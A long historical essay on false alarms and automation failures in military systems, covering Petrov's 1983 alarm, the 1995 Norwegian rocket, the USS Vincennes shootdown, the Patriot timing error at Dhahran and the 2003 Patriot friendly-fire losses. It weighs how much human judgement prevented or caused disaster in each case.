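The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. Soviet radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, roughly half the flight time of a missile from the United States. Petrov told the BBC that 23 minutes after he reported the alarm as false, he knew he had been right. He must therefore have made the report in the first few minutes, when the radars would have detected nothing even if the attack had been real.

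Petrov always said that he was unsure. In *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), an Associated Press report that the Los Angeles Times carried, he puts the odds at even. If we take that literally, he chose which mistake he would rather make without knowing that the alarm was false.

The rules Petrov worked under are less clear than most retellings suggest. He told the BBC that the decision had to rest on the computer's output, that the other operators were only a support service, and that there was no rule about how long he could think. The BBC calls his conduct a breach of his instructions. But Forden and colleagues say that the centre's task was to validate satellite warnings before they went to the main early-warning command post, and an officer with that task must be allowed to reject a warning.

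Petrov told the story for about two decades, and his versions do not always match. The BBC's article says in one place that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, and in another that he telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. Both can be true if he refused to confirm an attack and reported a fault instead. He also gave different motives. In TIME's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), he says he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war, but he told the Associated Press that he had no time for such thoughts and was only judging whether the data were reliable.

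General Yury Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces and took Petrov's report, made the incident public in the 1990s. He wrote in his memoirs that Petrov's correct actions had been duly noted. Petrov agreed that Votintsev praised him at first, but said he was then reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook. He believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat. The Associated Press reported that Petrov's commanding officer did not support him. Votintsev may have praised Petrov that night and then failed to defend him during the six-month investigation, when the designers' reputations were at risk.

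### How close the alarm came to a launch

In the popular version, Soviet rules called for immediate retaliation, so Petrov's telephone call prevented a nuclear war. Bruce Blair, the former missile launch officer, thought the false alarm was the closest the United States had come to an accidental nuclear war, because people throughout the Soviet system expected an attack and were ready to respond quickly.

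Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior Soviet figures were, to varying degrees, afraid of a Western first strike in 1983. The collection also includes a 1981 speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and Soviet leader by 1983, told the agency that its main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Three weeks before the alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

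Podvig accepts that Petrov acted bravely but rejects the idea that he stopped a launch. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," he says in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025). By his account, alerts passed automatically to higher command centres and finally to the General Staff and the national leadership. If the leaders had believed the alert, they would first have issued a preliminary command, which only allowed the communications system to carry a launch order. They would have ordered a launch only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

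Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, bases his argument partly on what the Soviet Union built. Its satellites could not detect launches from submarines, and its radar network had gaps. A country that meant to fire its missiles on warning alone would have needed to fix both problems. Soviet planners also expected a "period of tensions" lasting hours or days before any nuclear war, in which they could raise the alert level and protect their forces.

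Russian officials and officers have made a similar case, although they describe a different safeguard. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said neither country could even consider using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single source or system, because radars, satellites and intelligence would all have to agree. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation. That is a much weaker safeguard than waiting for explosions, since a false radar reading might have seemed to confirm the satellite alarm.

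Russia has an interest in saying that its system was safe, so the gaps in coverage are better evidence than the official statement. The gaps make a launch on the satellite alarm alone look very unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against smaller steps. A leadership that already thought it was in a period of tensions might have reacted to a confirmed alarm by dispersing or readying its forces, and the United States might have noticed.

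The leaders may not have heard of the alarm that night. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an unsourced list on GlobalSecurity.org, states that the alarm stayed within one part of the warning system and that no warning went to higher command posts. Podvig's account of automatic forwarding contradicts this, and Forden and colleagues infer from Petrov's recollections that the General Staff was already telephoning him for information.

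### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a large rocket rising from an island off Norway. The radars were working correctly. Norwegian and American scientists had launched the rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, to study the northern lights. Scientists had fired many research rockets from the same site, but none in this configuration.

The radars could measure little more than height and speed, and on both the rocket resembled a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile. In Forden and colleagues' account, the first two stages fell away below the radars' horizon. The third also burned out below it, but momentum carried the stage into view, where it trailed the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then climbed like a Trident on its second-stage motor, and the rocket shed its nosecone at about the same height and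 speed as a Trident would. Forden and colleagues are nearly certain that the radars' computers were programmed to sound an alarm when they detected this pattern.

The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it could still look like the start of a war because its path crossed the route that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. A single nuclear missile exploding high on that route could blind the Russian radars just before the main attack.

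President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time, which connected him to his military advisers. Officers reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. The scientists had sent notice of the launch in advance, but it evidently did not reach the people who needed it.

Forden writes that in 1995 Russia was "poised, for a few moments at least," to launch a full nuclear attack. This is hard to reconcile with his next point, that Yeltsin's display must have shown no massive attack on the way. Russia had a full set of Oko satellites at the time, and they had detected no launches from the American missile fields. Russian experts argue that the incident proves their system worked, since an ambiguous object appeared, the warning reached the president, and nobody fired. Podvig adds that the system was meant to detect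 a massive attack and was not required to detect isolated launches.

The sceptics have the better case on how likely a launch was, though Russia has never released the official details. The satellites could rule out an attack by land-based missiles, but they could not reliably see Tridents launched from the Atlantic or Pacific. They therefore showed that the main attack the rocket might have been preparing for had not begun, but not that the rocket itself was harmless.

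### Does the record prove the need for human judgement?

People who use these cases to argue for human control of nuclear weapons rely on four premises, although they seldom list them:

1. The automated system reported an attack that was not happening.
2. If nobody had been able to reject the report, a nuclear launch would have followed.
3. The person rejected it by using knowledge or caution that a machine could not have had.
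4. Other people in the same job would usually do the same.

Nobody disputes that the 1983 report was false. Whether it would have led to a launch depends on who or what had been in the officer's place. If a machine had controlled the missiles directly, the report might well have led to a launch, but the Soviet Union had no such arrangement. If another officer had confirmed the alarm, a launch would still have had to pass through the layers of command that Podvig describes.

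Petrov's best reason for doubt was that nobody starts a war with a few missiles. A programmer could have built that reasoning into the computer too, with a rule that it must not announce an attack until it had counted, say, 50 launches. The rule would have suited a system that existed to detect a massive attack. A defender of human judgement can fairly reply that nobody had written the rule, and that a person can supply one the designers forgot. That is probably the most valuable lesson of Petrov's case. But a person's improvised rule can also be wrong. An officer who applied Petrov's reasoning in 1995 would have ignored the single missile that Russia feared would blind its radars.

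Petrov told the BBC that any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm. He said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that the others had learned to give and obey orders. If he was right, the outcome that night depended on who was on duty. People in the Soviet Union also made the decisions that led to the destruction of the Korean airliner that month, which killed 269 people.

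This points to a selection effect. Writers collect cases in which a person rejected a false alarm, which makes it seem that people reject false alarms. Alarms that people caused get less attention. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* lists one from March 1979, when a crew testing a backup computer switched it to combat mode without hearing that a simulated missile path had been disconnected.

Selection bias is more severe for nuclear war, because if any alarm had led to one, there might be no historians to add it to the list. Even ignoring that problem, the list is too short to prove much. Forden counts four serious alarms, in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995. If each had an independent probability p of leading to war, the chance that none would was (1 − p)⁴. That is about 66% if p is 10%, and still about 6% if p is 50%. Four alarms without a war therefore make very high values of p unlikely, but they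 can hardly distinguish a risk of 10% from a risk of nearly zero. If only survivors can count the alarms, they would find that all four had ended without war whatever p was.

The main rival explanation for the escapes is that independent sensors showed the alarms to be false. In the two American alarms and in 1995, officers could see that satellites had detected no mass launch. The 1983 alarm is different because the satellite was at fault, and Petrov acted before the radars could contradict it. If he had done nothing, the radars would have shown about ten minutes later that no missiles were coming, and a machine that had to wait for both kinds of sensor would not have launched either. The case for Petrov's judgement is therefore strongest if Soviet leaders would have acted within those ten minutes, which Podvig and Dvorkin deny.

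Political context matters because it changes how likely officers think an attack is before any alarm sounds. Suppose, using invented figures, that an alarm is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at any other time. If officers put the chance of an attack that night at one in a million, the alarm raises it to about 0.1%. If they put it at one in a thousand, the same alarm raises it to about 50%. In 1995 hardly anyone in Moscow had reason to expect an American attack. In 1983 many of Petrov's superiors did, so they might have read the same screen very differently. Knowledge of the political situation can help a person judge an alarm, but if that person is frightened, the fear can affect the judgment too.

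### Perrow, Sagan and the layers of defence

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, in that their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next, with little time to stop and think. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent. Adding safety devices may not help, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

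The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this theory against the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the rival theory, organisations can run dangerous technology very safely if they make safety a priority, train constantly, learn from mistakes and build in backups. Sagan had expected the nuclear forces to support the rival theory, since they had never started an accidental war, but he found a long series of close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better.

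One near miss came at the end of the Cuban missile crisis. On 28 October 1962, operators at a radar in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba to Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a real satellite came over the horizon. Nobody had planned for both happening at once, and the operators mistook the combination for a launch.

Sagan also found that a backup could create a danger. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near the Thule radar station. If the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 a B-52 on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion. If one had done so at the station, the Air Force would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as it would in a Soviet attack.

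The obvious reply is that the safeguards have held every time. A false alarm has to get past the duty officer, the other sensors, the senior commanders and the political leaders before anyone launches. If each of those four layers stops nine false alarms in ten, and they fail independently, only one false alarm in 10,000 gets through all four.

Sagan's evidence casts doubt on the assumption that each layer judges an alarm independently. Duty officers, commanders and leaders may share the same training, the same data and the same fear of attack. In the worst case, whatever persuades one of them persuades them all, and one alarm in ten gets through. The true figure lies between that and the figure for full independence. The 1983 alarm does little to narrow that range, because Petrov rejected it near the bottom of the chain of command, and the people above him never had to judge an alarm that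 he had confirmed.

Podvig's account answers part of Perrow's argument. Perrow's theory predicts disaster only when a complex system is also tightly coupled, and a force that waits for explosions before it fires has a lot of slack. If Podvig is right, the Soviet Union had a poor warning system but used it fairly safely. The United States had better satellites, but its option to launch during an attack gave it less slack.

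## The USS Vincennes and the Dhahran missile failure, 1988 to 1991

In the nuclear false alarms, officers rejected incorrect reports from their warning systems. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser, had correct data from their computer but acted on something else. They mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Sixty-five of them were children or infants, according to the Islamic Republic of Iran's *Memorial* (1990), its written case against the United States at the International Court of Justice.

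In February 1991 a US Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, made the opposite error when it failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's clock had drifted, so it searched the wrong part of the sky for the missile.

### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles that can track several hundred aircraft at once. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and its radar operators could not even judge an aircraft's size. A military expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range* described the system as all automatic except for identification, which people did from various clues. Rochlin points out in a working paper on the shootdown that the Navy had designed such ships for the open ocean. In the strait, the Vincennes was only 47 nautical miles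 from the airfield at Bandar Abbas, which both airliners and fighters used.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran and Iraq were at war and both attacking merchant ships, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit the US frigate Stark by mistake the year before. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. That morning Iranian gunboats had fired on the ship's helicopter. The Vincennes had been shelling gunboats for four minutes when Flight 655 took off. One of its guns then jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointing at the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the operations room.

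In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The two diverged more and more as the aircraft approached the ship.

| Iranian time | Distance (nautical miles) | Aegis data | What crew members reported or later recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:17 | 47 | Aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, civilian code | "Unknown, assumed enemy" |
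| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 feet, 334 knots | A military code; an F-14 |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 feet, 360 knots | Aircraft starting to descend |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Continuous reports of falling altitude |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | About 7,800 feet and descending, 445 knots |

The Vincennes fired its first missile at the time shown in the last row of the table, and the missile hit the airliner at 13,500 feet. Flight 655 had climbed steadily since takeoff. It was inside its assigned 20-mile-wide airway, about three miles from the centre line.

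The airliner was also transmitting its assigned air traffic control code, 6760, in the identification friend or foe (IFF) mode that the military calls Mode III. Both civilian and military aircraft can use this mode, so the code suggested an airliner but did not prove it was one. When the track first appeared, the identification supervisor on the Vincennes looked for the flight in a timetable. Flight 655 was due out at 9:50 and took off at 10:17. Iran argues that 9:50 was the time for leaving the gate, with take-off expected 10 to 15 minutes later, which would make the flight 12 to 17 minutes late rather than 27.

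The ship's captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He had meant to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but held back because nobody had detected a fighter's radar.

### A stray military code and a reused track number

Only military aircraft use Mode II. At 10:20 the identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The reply appeared on a separate indicator that accepted signals only from an area the operator had set, and this area did not follow a selected aircraft as it moved. According to Fogarty, the supervisor selected Flight 655 at take-off and did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds, so the indicator was still picking up replies from around Bandar Abbas after the airliner had left.

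A military aircraft parked there could have sent the reply. It would normally have been too low for its signal to reach the ship, but that day a layer of air near the sea was carrying radio signals unusually far. Nobody identified the aircraft, so this is only a likely explanation. The tapes show that the main Aegis computer, which matched each reply to a track, never recorded a Mode II reply from Flight 655. Another officer, the tactical information coordinator, recalled checking again and getting only Mode III. By then operators were repeating "F-14" over the internal voice circuit, and one of them attached the label to the track on the large screens.

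The track number may also have caused confusion. Ships in the Gulf shared their tracks over a radio data link. The Vincennes gave the airliner the number 4474, and a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, reported the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks to one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, all without alerting the operators.

*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, gives Rogers's account of what happened next. Another ship assigned the number 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, an operator typed in the old number, and the console displayed the speed and altitude of the A-6, which was descending.

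Fogarty's report says that no track mix-up of this kind occurred, but it bases this on the finding that no two aircraft shared the number 4131, and Rogers's account is about 4474. The tapes partly support Rogers's account. At 10:22 one operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. That speed is close to the 445 knots the crew reported for the supposed fighter, and more than 60 knots faster than the airliner ever flew. Anyone who saw 11,900 feet and then the airliner's true altitude of about 10,000 feet could easily have concluded that the airliner was diving.

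Dotterway tests the idea by correlating altitude with distance. With the 4474 reading included, the correlation is only −0.29. Without it, the correlation is −0.997, about what we would expect from one aircraft climbing steadily as it approached. This confirms that the reading came from a second aircraft, but not that the reports of a dive came from that reading. The reused number may have started the mistake, but it can't have sustained it, because the computer dropped 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator looked at it and the reports of a dive went on until the ship fired its missiles.

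### Expectation and the reports of a dive

Rogers and his senior officers watched four large screens, each about a metre square, which showed every aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its altitude. An officer had to read the altitude from a small readout on a console, and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Rogers, who was concentrating on the gunboats, relied on what people told him.

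The tactical information coordinator called out the aircraft's distance and altitude whenever there was a gap on the crowded voice circuit. His figures were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. He then began to report that it was descending, although his readout would have shown it climbing. Towards the end he was shouting. Rogers's air-warfare adviser, who later testified that he "had no reason to doubt" these reports, passed them on without checking his own readout.

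Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain how this could happen. They proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is already sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The coordinator was certain that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking aircraft might well dive. Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation. The coordinator may have called out distances, which really were falling, and listeners may have mistaken them for altitudes, or he may have confused the two numbers himself.

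The tapes cannot show which of these happened, because they recorded what the consoles displayed and not what people saw. Either way, expectation helps explain why nobody corrected the mistake. The adviser had the right number in front of him but did not look at it, because the report agreed with what he already believed.

Some of the testimony is also unreliable. The air control supervisor remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet, but Aegis recorded that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea. Other witnesses gave the same figure, so some of the people who later reported a dive may not have believed before the launch that the aircraft was descending.

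At least some of the crew read the data correctly. The operators who warned the aircraft by radio gave its altitude as 7,000 feet, then 9,000, then 10,000, all close to the true values. At 10:21 an officer who had noticed the slow climb jumped up and told Rogers it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this.

The crew's initial assumption that the aircraft was a fighter was less foolish than it looks in hindsight. In April, Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during another battle with US ships, so a fight in progress made a fighter more likely. On base rates alone, though, an airliner was the better guess. Iran's Memorial counts 66 commercial flights on the route in the month before the shootdown, while US ships challenged seven Iranian F-14s anywhere in the Gulf between mid-June and 2 July. The crew went wrong later, when they became more confident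 even though the aircraft kept climbing and the military code did not reappear.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. Without the F-14 label, he argued, it would have remained an unidentified aircraft that Rogers had to assume was hostile. Fogarty himself thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

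That seems closer to the truth. Fogarty calls altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile, and Crowe's argument would justify shooting down almost any silent aircraft flying towards a ship during a fight. The Cove, an Australian Army site, goes further and suggests that Aegis might have classified Flight 655 as friendly in automatic mode. This is harder to believe because Aegis could not identify aircraft types, although it would at least have recorded the climb correctly.

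### Disputes over the Navy's account

The first official statements were badly wrong. On the day of the shootdown, President Reagan called it a "proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). Crowe told reporters that the aircraft had been outside its air corridor, diving, and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these claims with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all three.

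The two governments argued over why the airliner had not answered the ships' warnings. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, counted eleven warnings and found that seven went out on a military frequency the airliner could not receive (UPI, 1988). The other four were on an emergency frequency that the airline told its pilots to monitor at all times. Crowe called the failure to respond negligent, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to be listening.

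It is doubtful that listening would have helped. One warning addressed an "unknown aircraft" by its course, position and a speed of 316 knots, which was its ground speed and can differ from the airspeed on a pilot's instruments. ICAO found that only the last warning, from the Sides, was specific enough for the pilot to recognise his own aircraft. According to Iran's Memorial, it came 39 seconds before the missile hit, and the pilot spent 11 of those seconds talking to Bandar Abbas. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing* reported that the Vincennes could not hear those conversations. The airliner's silence was therefore poor evidence of hostility, as a missing IFF reply would have been.

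Iran rejected "scenario fulfillment". Its Memorial argues that a dozen people with consoles could not all have misread such simple figures, and that the correct altitudes in the radio warnings prove the crew knew the aircraft was climbing. Iran concludes that the crew did not misidentify the airliner. The warnings are strong evidence against the idea that everyone misread the data, but they are compatible with a few people making the mistake and Rogers happening to listen to them. Iran has a stronger case when it complains that the Navy's published report has hundreds of deletions, and that ICAO took much of its account from that report.

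The crew of the Sides had much the same data as the Vincennes and did better. Some of its operators recognised the aircraft as a commercial flight. Its captain, David Carlson, decided that the aircraft was no threat, but this is weaker evidence than Iran claims. His reasons included the aircraft's path, which would not bring it close to the Sides, and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, so his decision not to fire could have been right even if he had mistaken the aircraft's type.

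Carlson later wrote that the Vincennes had been "consistently aggressive" for a month and that someone had nicknamed it "Robo Cruiser". If he was right, part of the fault lay in decisions made before anyone checked the aircraft's altitude. Rogers chose to approach the gunboats, which left him a few minutes to judge anything that took off from Bandar Abbas. Iran also says the US ships were inside its territorial waters, while the ship's crew described the waters as international in their warnings.

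The Navy disciplined nobody. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser, but the defence secretary withdrew it on Crowe's advice. Fogarty and Crowe both said that Aegis had worked as designed, but asked the Navy to change it. Fogarty wanted an option to display altitude on the large screens, and an IFF indicator whose listening area would follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

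### The timing error at Dhahran

After a Patriot radar detects a possible missile, the computer predicts where the object should appear next and processes only the echoes from a small area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer classifies it as a missile and keeps tracking it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer does not process the missile's echo, and the battery has no target to fire at.

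The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. As GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains, the clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert that count into seconds. The natural way is to multiply by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Its digits run 0.000110011001100... without end, and the Patriot's registers held only 24 bits. GAO does not print the stored value, but its results match a tenth cut off after 23 binary places, presumably with the remaining bit used for the sign:

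Stored value = 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046

Error per tick ≈ 0.1 − 0.0999999046 ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, which is 360,000 seconds or 3.6 million ticks:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A timing error of a third of a second matters because a Scud moves so fast. GAO multiplied the error by the Scud's speed to calculate how far the range gate had shifted. The last column extrapolates from an Israeli measurement of a 20% shift after eight hours.

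| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Once the shift reached 50%, the missile was outside the gate and Patriot could not track it. At Dhahran the shift was five times as large. The distances assume a speed of about 2,000 metres a second, but GAO's text gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second. At the lower speed the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, and the missile would still be outside the gate.

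GAO's explanation also leaves out a step. To predict where a missile will be, the computer needs only the time since the last detection, which is the difference between two clock times. If it had converted both using the same slightly low value for a tenth of a second, nearly all the error would have cancelled, because the clock was slow by only one part in a million. The large shift makes sense only if the program compared a time converted with the low value against a more accurate one. So the fault was probably an inconsistency between parts of the program rather than rounding alone.

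On 25 February 1991 the Scud hit a barracks, and the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported 97 wounded. The timing error explains why the battery fired no Patriots, but nobody can know whether they would have hit the Scud.

### Why the correction came a day late

Engineers had designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. Batteries were supposed to move often to avoid detection and to run for only a few hours in one place. Each restart reset the clock to zero. After four hours, the timing error would have shifted the gate for a target flying at twice the speed of sound by about nine metres, which nobody would have noticed.

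In Saudi Arabia the Army put the batteries in fixed positions and left them running, against missiles more than twice as fast as the aircraft in the original plan. The system was brittle because it depended on conditions that kept the error small. Those conditions no longer held, although no part had broken and the arithmetic was unchanged.

The Army found out about the error two weeks before the attack. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, and on 11 February the project office in Alabama received the crews' measurement of the 20% shift. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The project office confirmed the error and released corrected software on 16 February. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud hit.

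Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. Ding (2024), in the Texas National Security Review, argues instead that the specialists did not hurry because they did not believe anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding uses the case to argue against Perrow's theory of normal accidents, because people understood this fault and had a remedy. In Ding's view, communication failed between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software.

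The record of the warning supports Ding. On 21 February the project office told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long. It could have calculated the answer from the Israeli figures, since a shift of 20% in eight hours becomes 50% in 20. Nobody there did so, because officials assumed that no crew would run a battery long enough for it to matter. The corrected software had to travel to Saudi Arabia by air and road, but the office could have used the same message to tell crews to restart every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time.

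The soldiers at Dhahran could have done little with the information on their console. When the gate is in the wrong place, the console shows no missile, just as it does when none is coming. Neither requiring a person to approve each shot nor using Patriot's automatic mode would have helped, because the computer had no target to engage. The crew needed to learn from another source that the clock error became dangerous after about 20 hours.

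The Vincennes crew had the correct altitude on display, and a habit of checking alarming reports against the readout might have saved the airliner. At Dhahran, reading the screen more carefully would not have helped. Only people who could compare the system's output with another source could have caught the error, as the Israelis had done with their recorders. After the war, the Army also ran an endurance test to find out whether running the system for long periods caused any other faults.

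## Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado bomber and a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, killing the three people on board. The batteries fired because their screens showed missiles that were not there. This was a different failure from the one at Dhahran in 1991, when a battery with a drifting clock failed to fire at a real missile.

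### A firing mode from nuclear defence

Hawley considers Patriot's semi-automatic mode, in which an operator authorises each shot, only slightly more automated than its predecessor, Hawk. Automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone intervenes, was a much bigger change. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the designers had adapted the rules for this mode from Safeguard.

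Safeguard, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s, was the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles. It was designed to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission to start, the computer controlled the battle. Hawley thinks this degree of automation was reasonable, because few friendly objects fly that high and letting a nuclear warhead through is far worse than wasting an interceptor.

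Patriot covers the lower sky, where bombers, airliners, helicopters and drones all fly. Real attacks make up a much smaller share of the objects there than they did for Safeguard, and a mistaken shot can kill an allied crew. Rules that were sensible for Safeguard could therefore be dangerous for Patriot. Patriot's automatic mode was also mostly "all-or-none", in Hawley's words, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement while the computer was running it.

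Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode, but the studies suggested that the algorithms were too brittle to use against aircraft, and the Army at first told units not to use automatic mode. It kept the mode because the Safeguard rules were already available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

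The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's attitude. Crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to control each step of an interception. President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, that the system had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds. A congressional panel concluded the next year that it had shot down no more than four of 47, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* explains that most of the Patriots exploded in the sky whether or not they hit anything, which made them look successful.

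Even if Patriot had intercepted every Scud in the 1991 Gulf War, that would have been poor evidence that it could tell a missile from a friendly aircraft. Hawley heard several accounts of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but says that the Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. After the 2003 losses, a senior specialist on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the 1992 paper "predicted everything that happened". The Army Research Laboratory later published a version of it as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005).

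CBS News reports that Patriot crews also had friendly-fire problems in Army exercises with simulated missiles in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one case they would have shot down four F-16s flying together if the missiles had been real. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, found that information about these errors never reached operator training. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for the classification errors, but nobody tested whether they could. The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question".

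### The loss of the Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. As the pilot began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions. The symbol on the battery crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. The crew fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

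The computer classified missiles mainly by how they flew and whether they answered IFF. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) attributes this to the Army's need to use Patriot in many countries. The board thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles during the war, so every alarm of this type was bound to be false, however accurate the classifier was.

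Coalition aircraft could identify themselves by an encrypted IFF signal, Mode 4, or a simpler unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's was not. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's equipment before the engines started, and a British missile unit that routinely checked departing aircraft logged no fault, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during its flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that did not trigger the cockpit warning. The airmen had no reason to think they needed to use the procedure for returning without IFF.

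The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributing factor, although a power failure that stopped Mode 4 might have stopped Mode 1 as well. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. McCarthy points out that this left Mode 4 as their only way to identify the aircraft.

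Other rules should have protected an aircraft that did not respond to IFF. In FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*, a Patriot battery commander says crews were not allowed to fire at an unidentified aircraft in an approved corridor, even if its IFF had failed. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, adds that Patriot had no assigned air-defence role in the war. It was used to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. But the protections for aircraft no longer applied once the computer had classified the Tornado as a missile.

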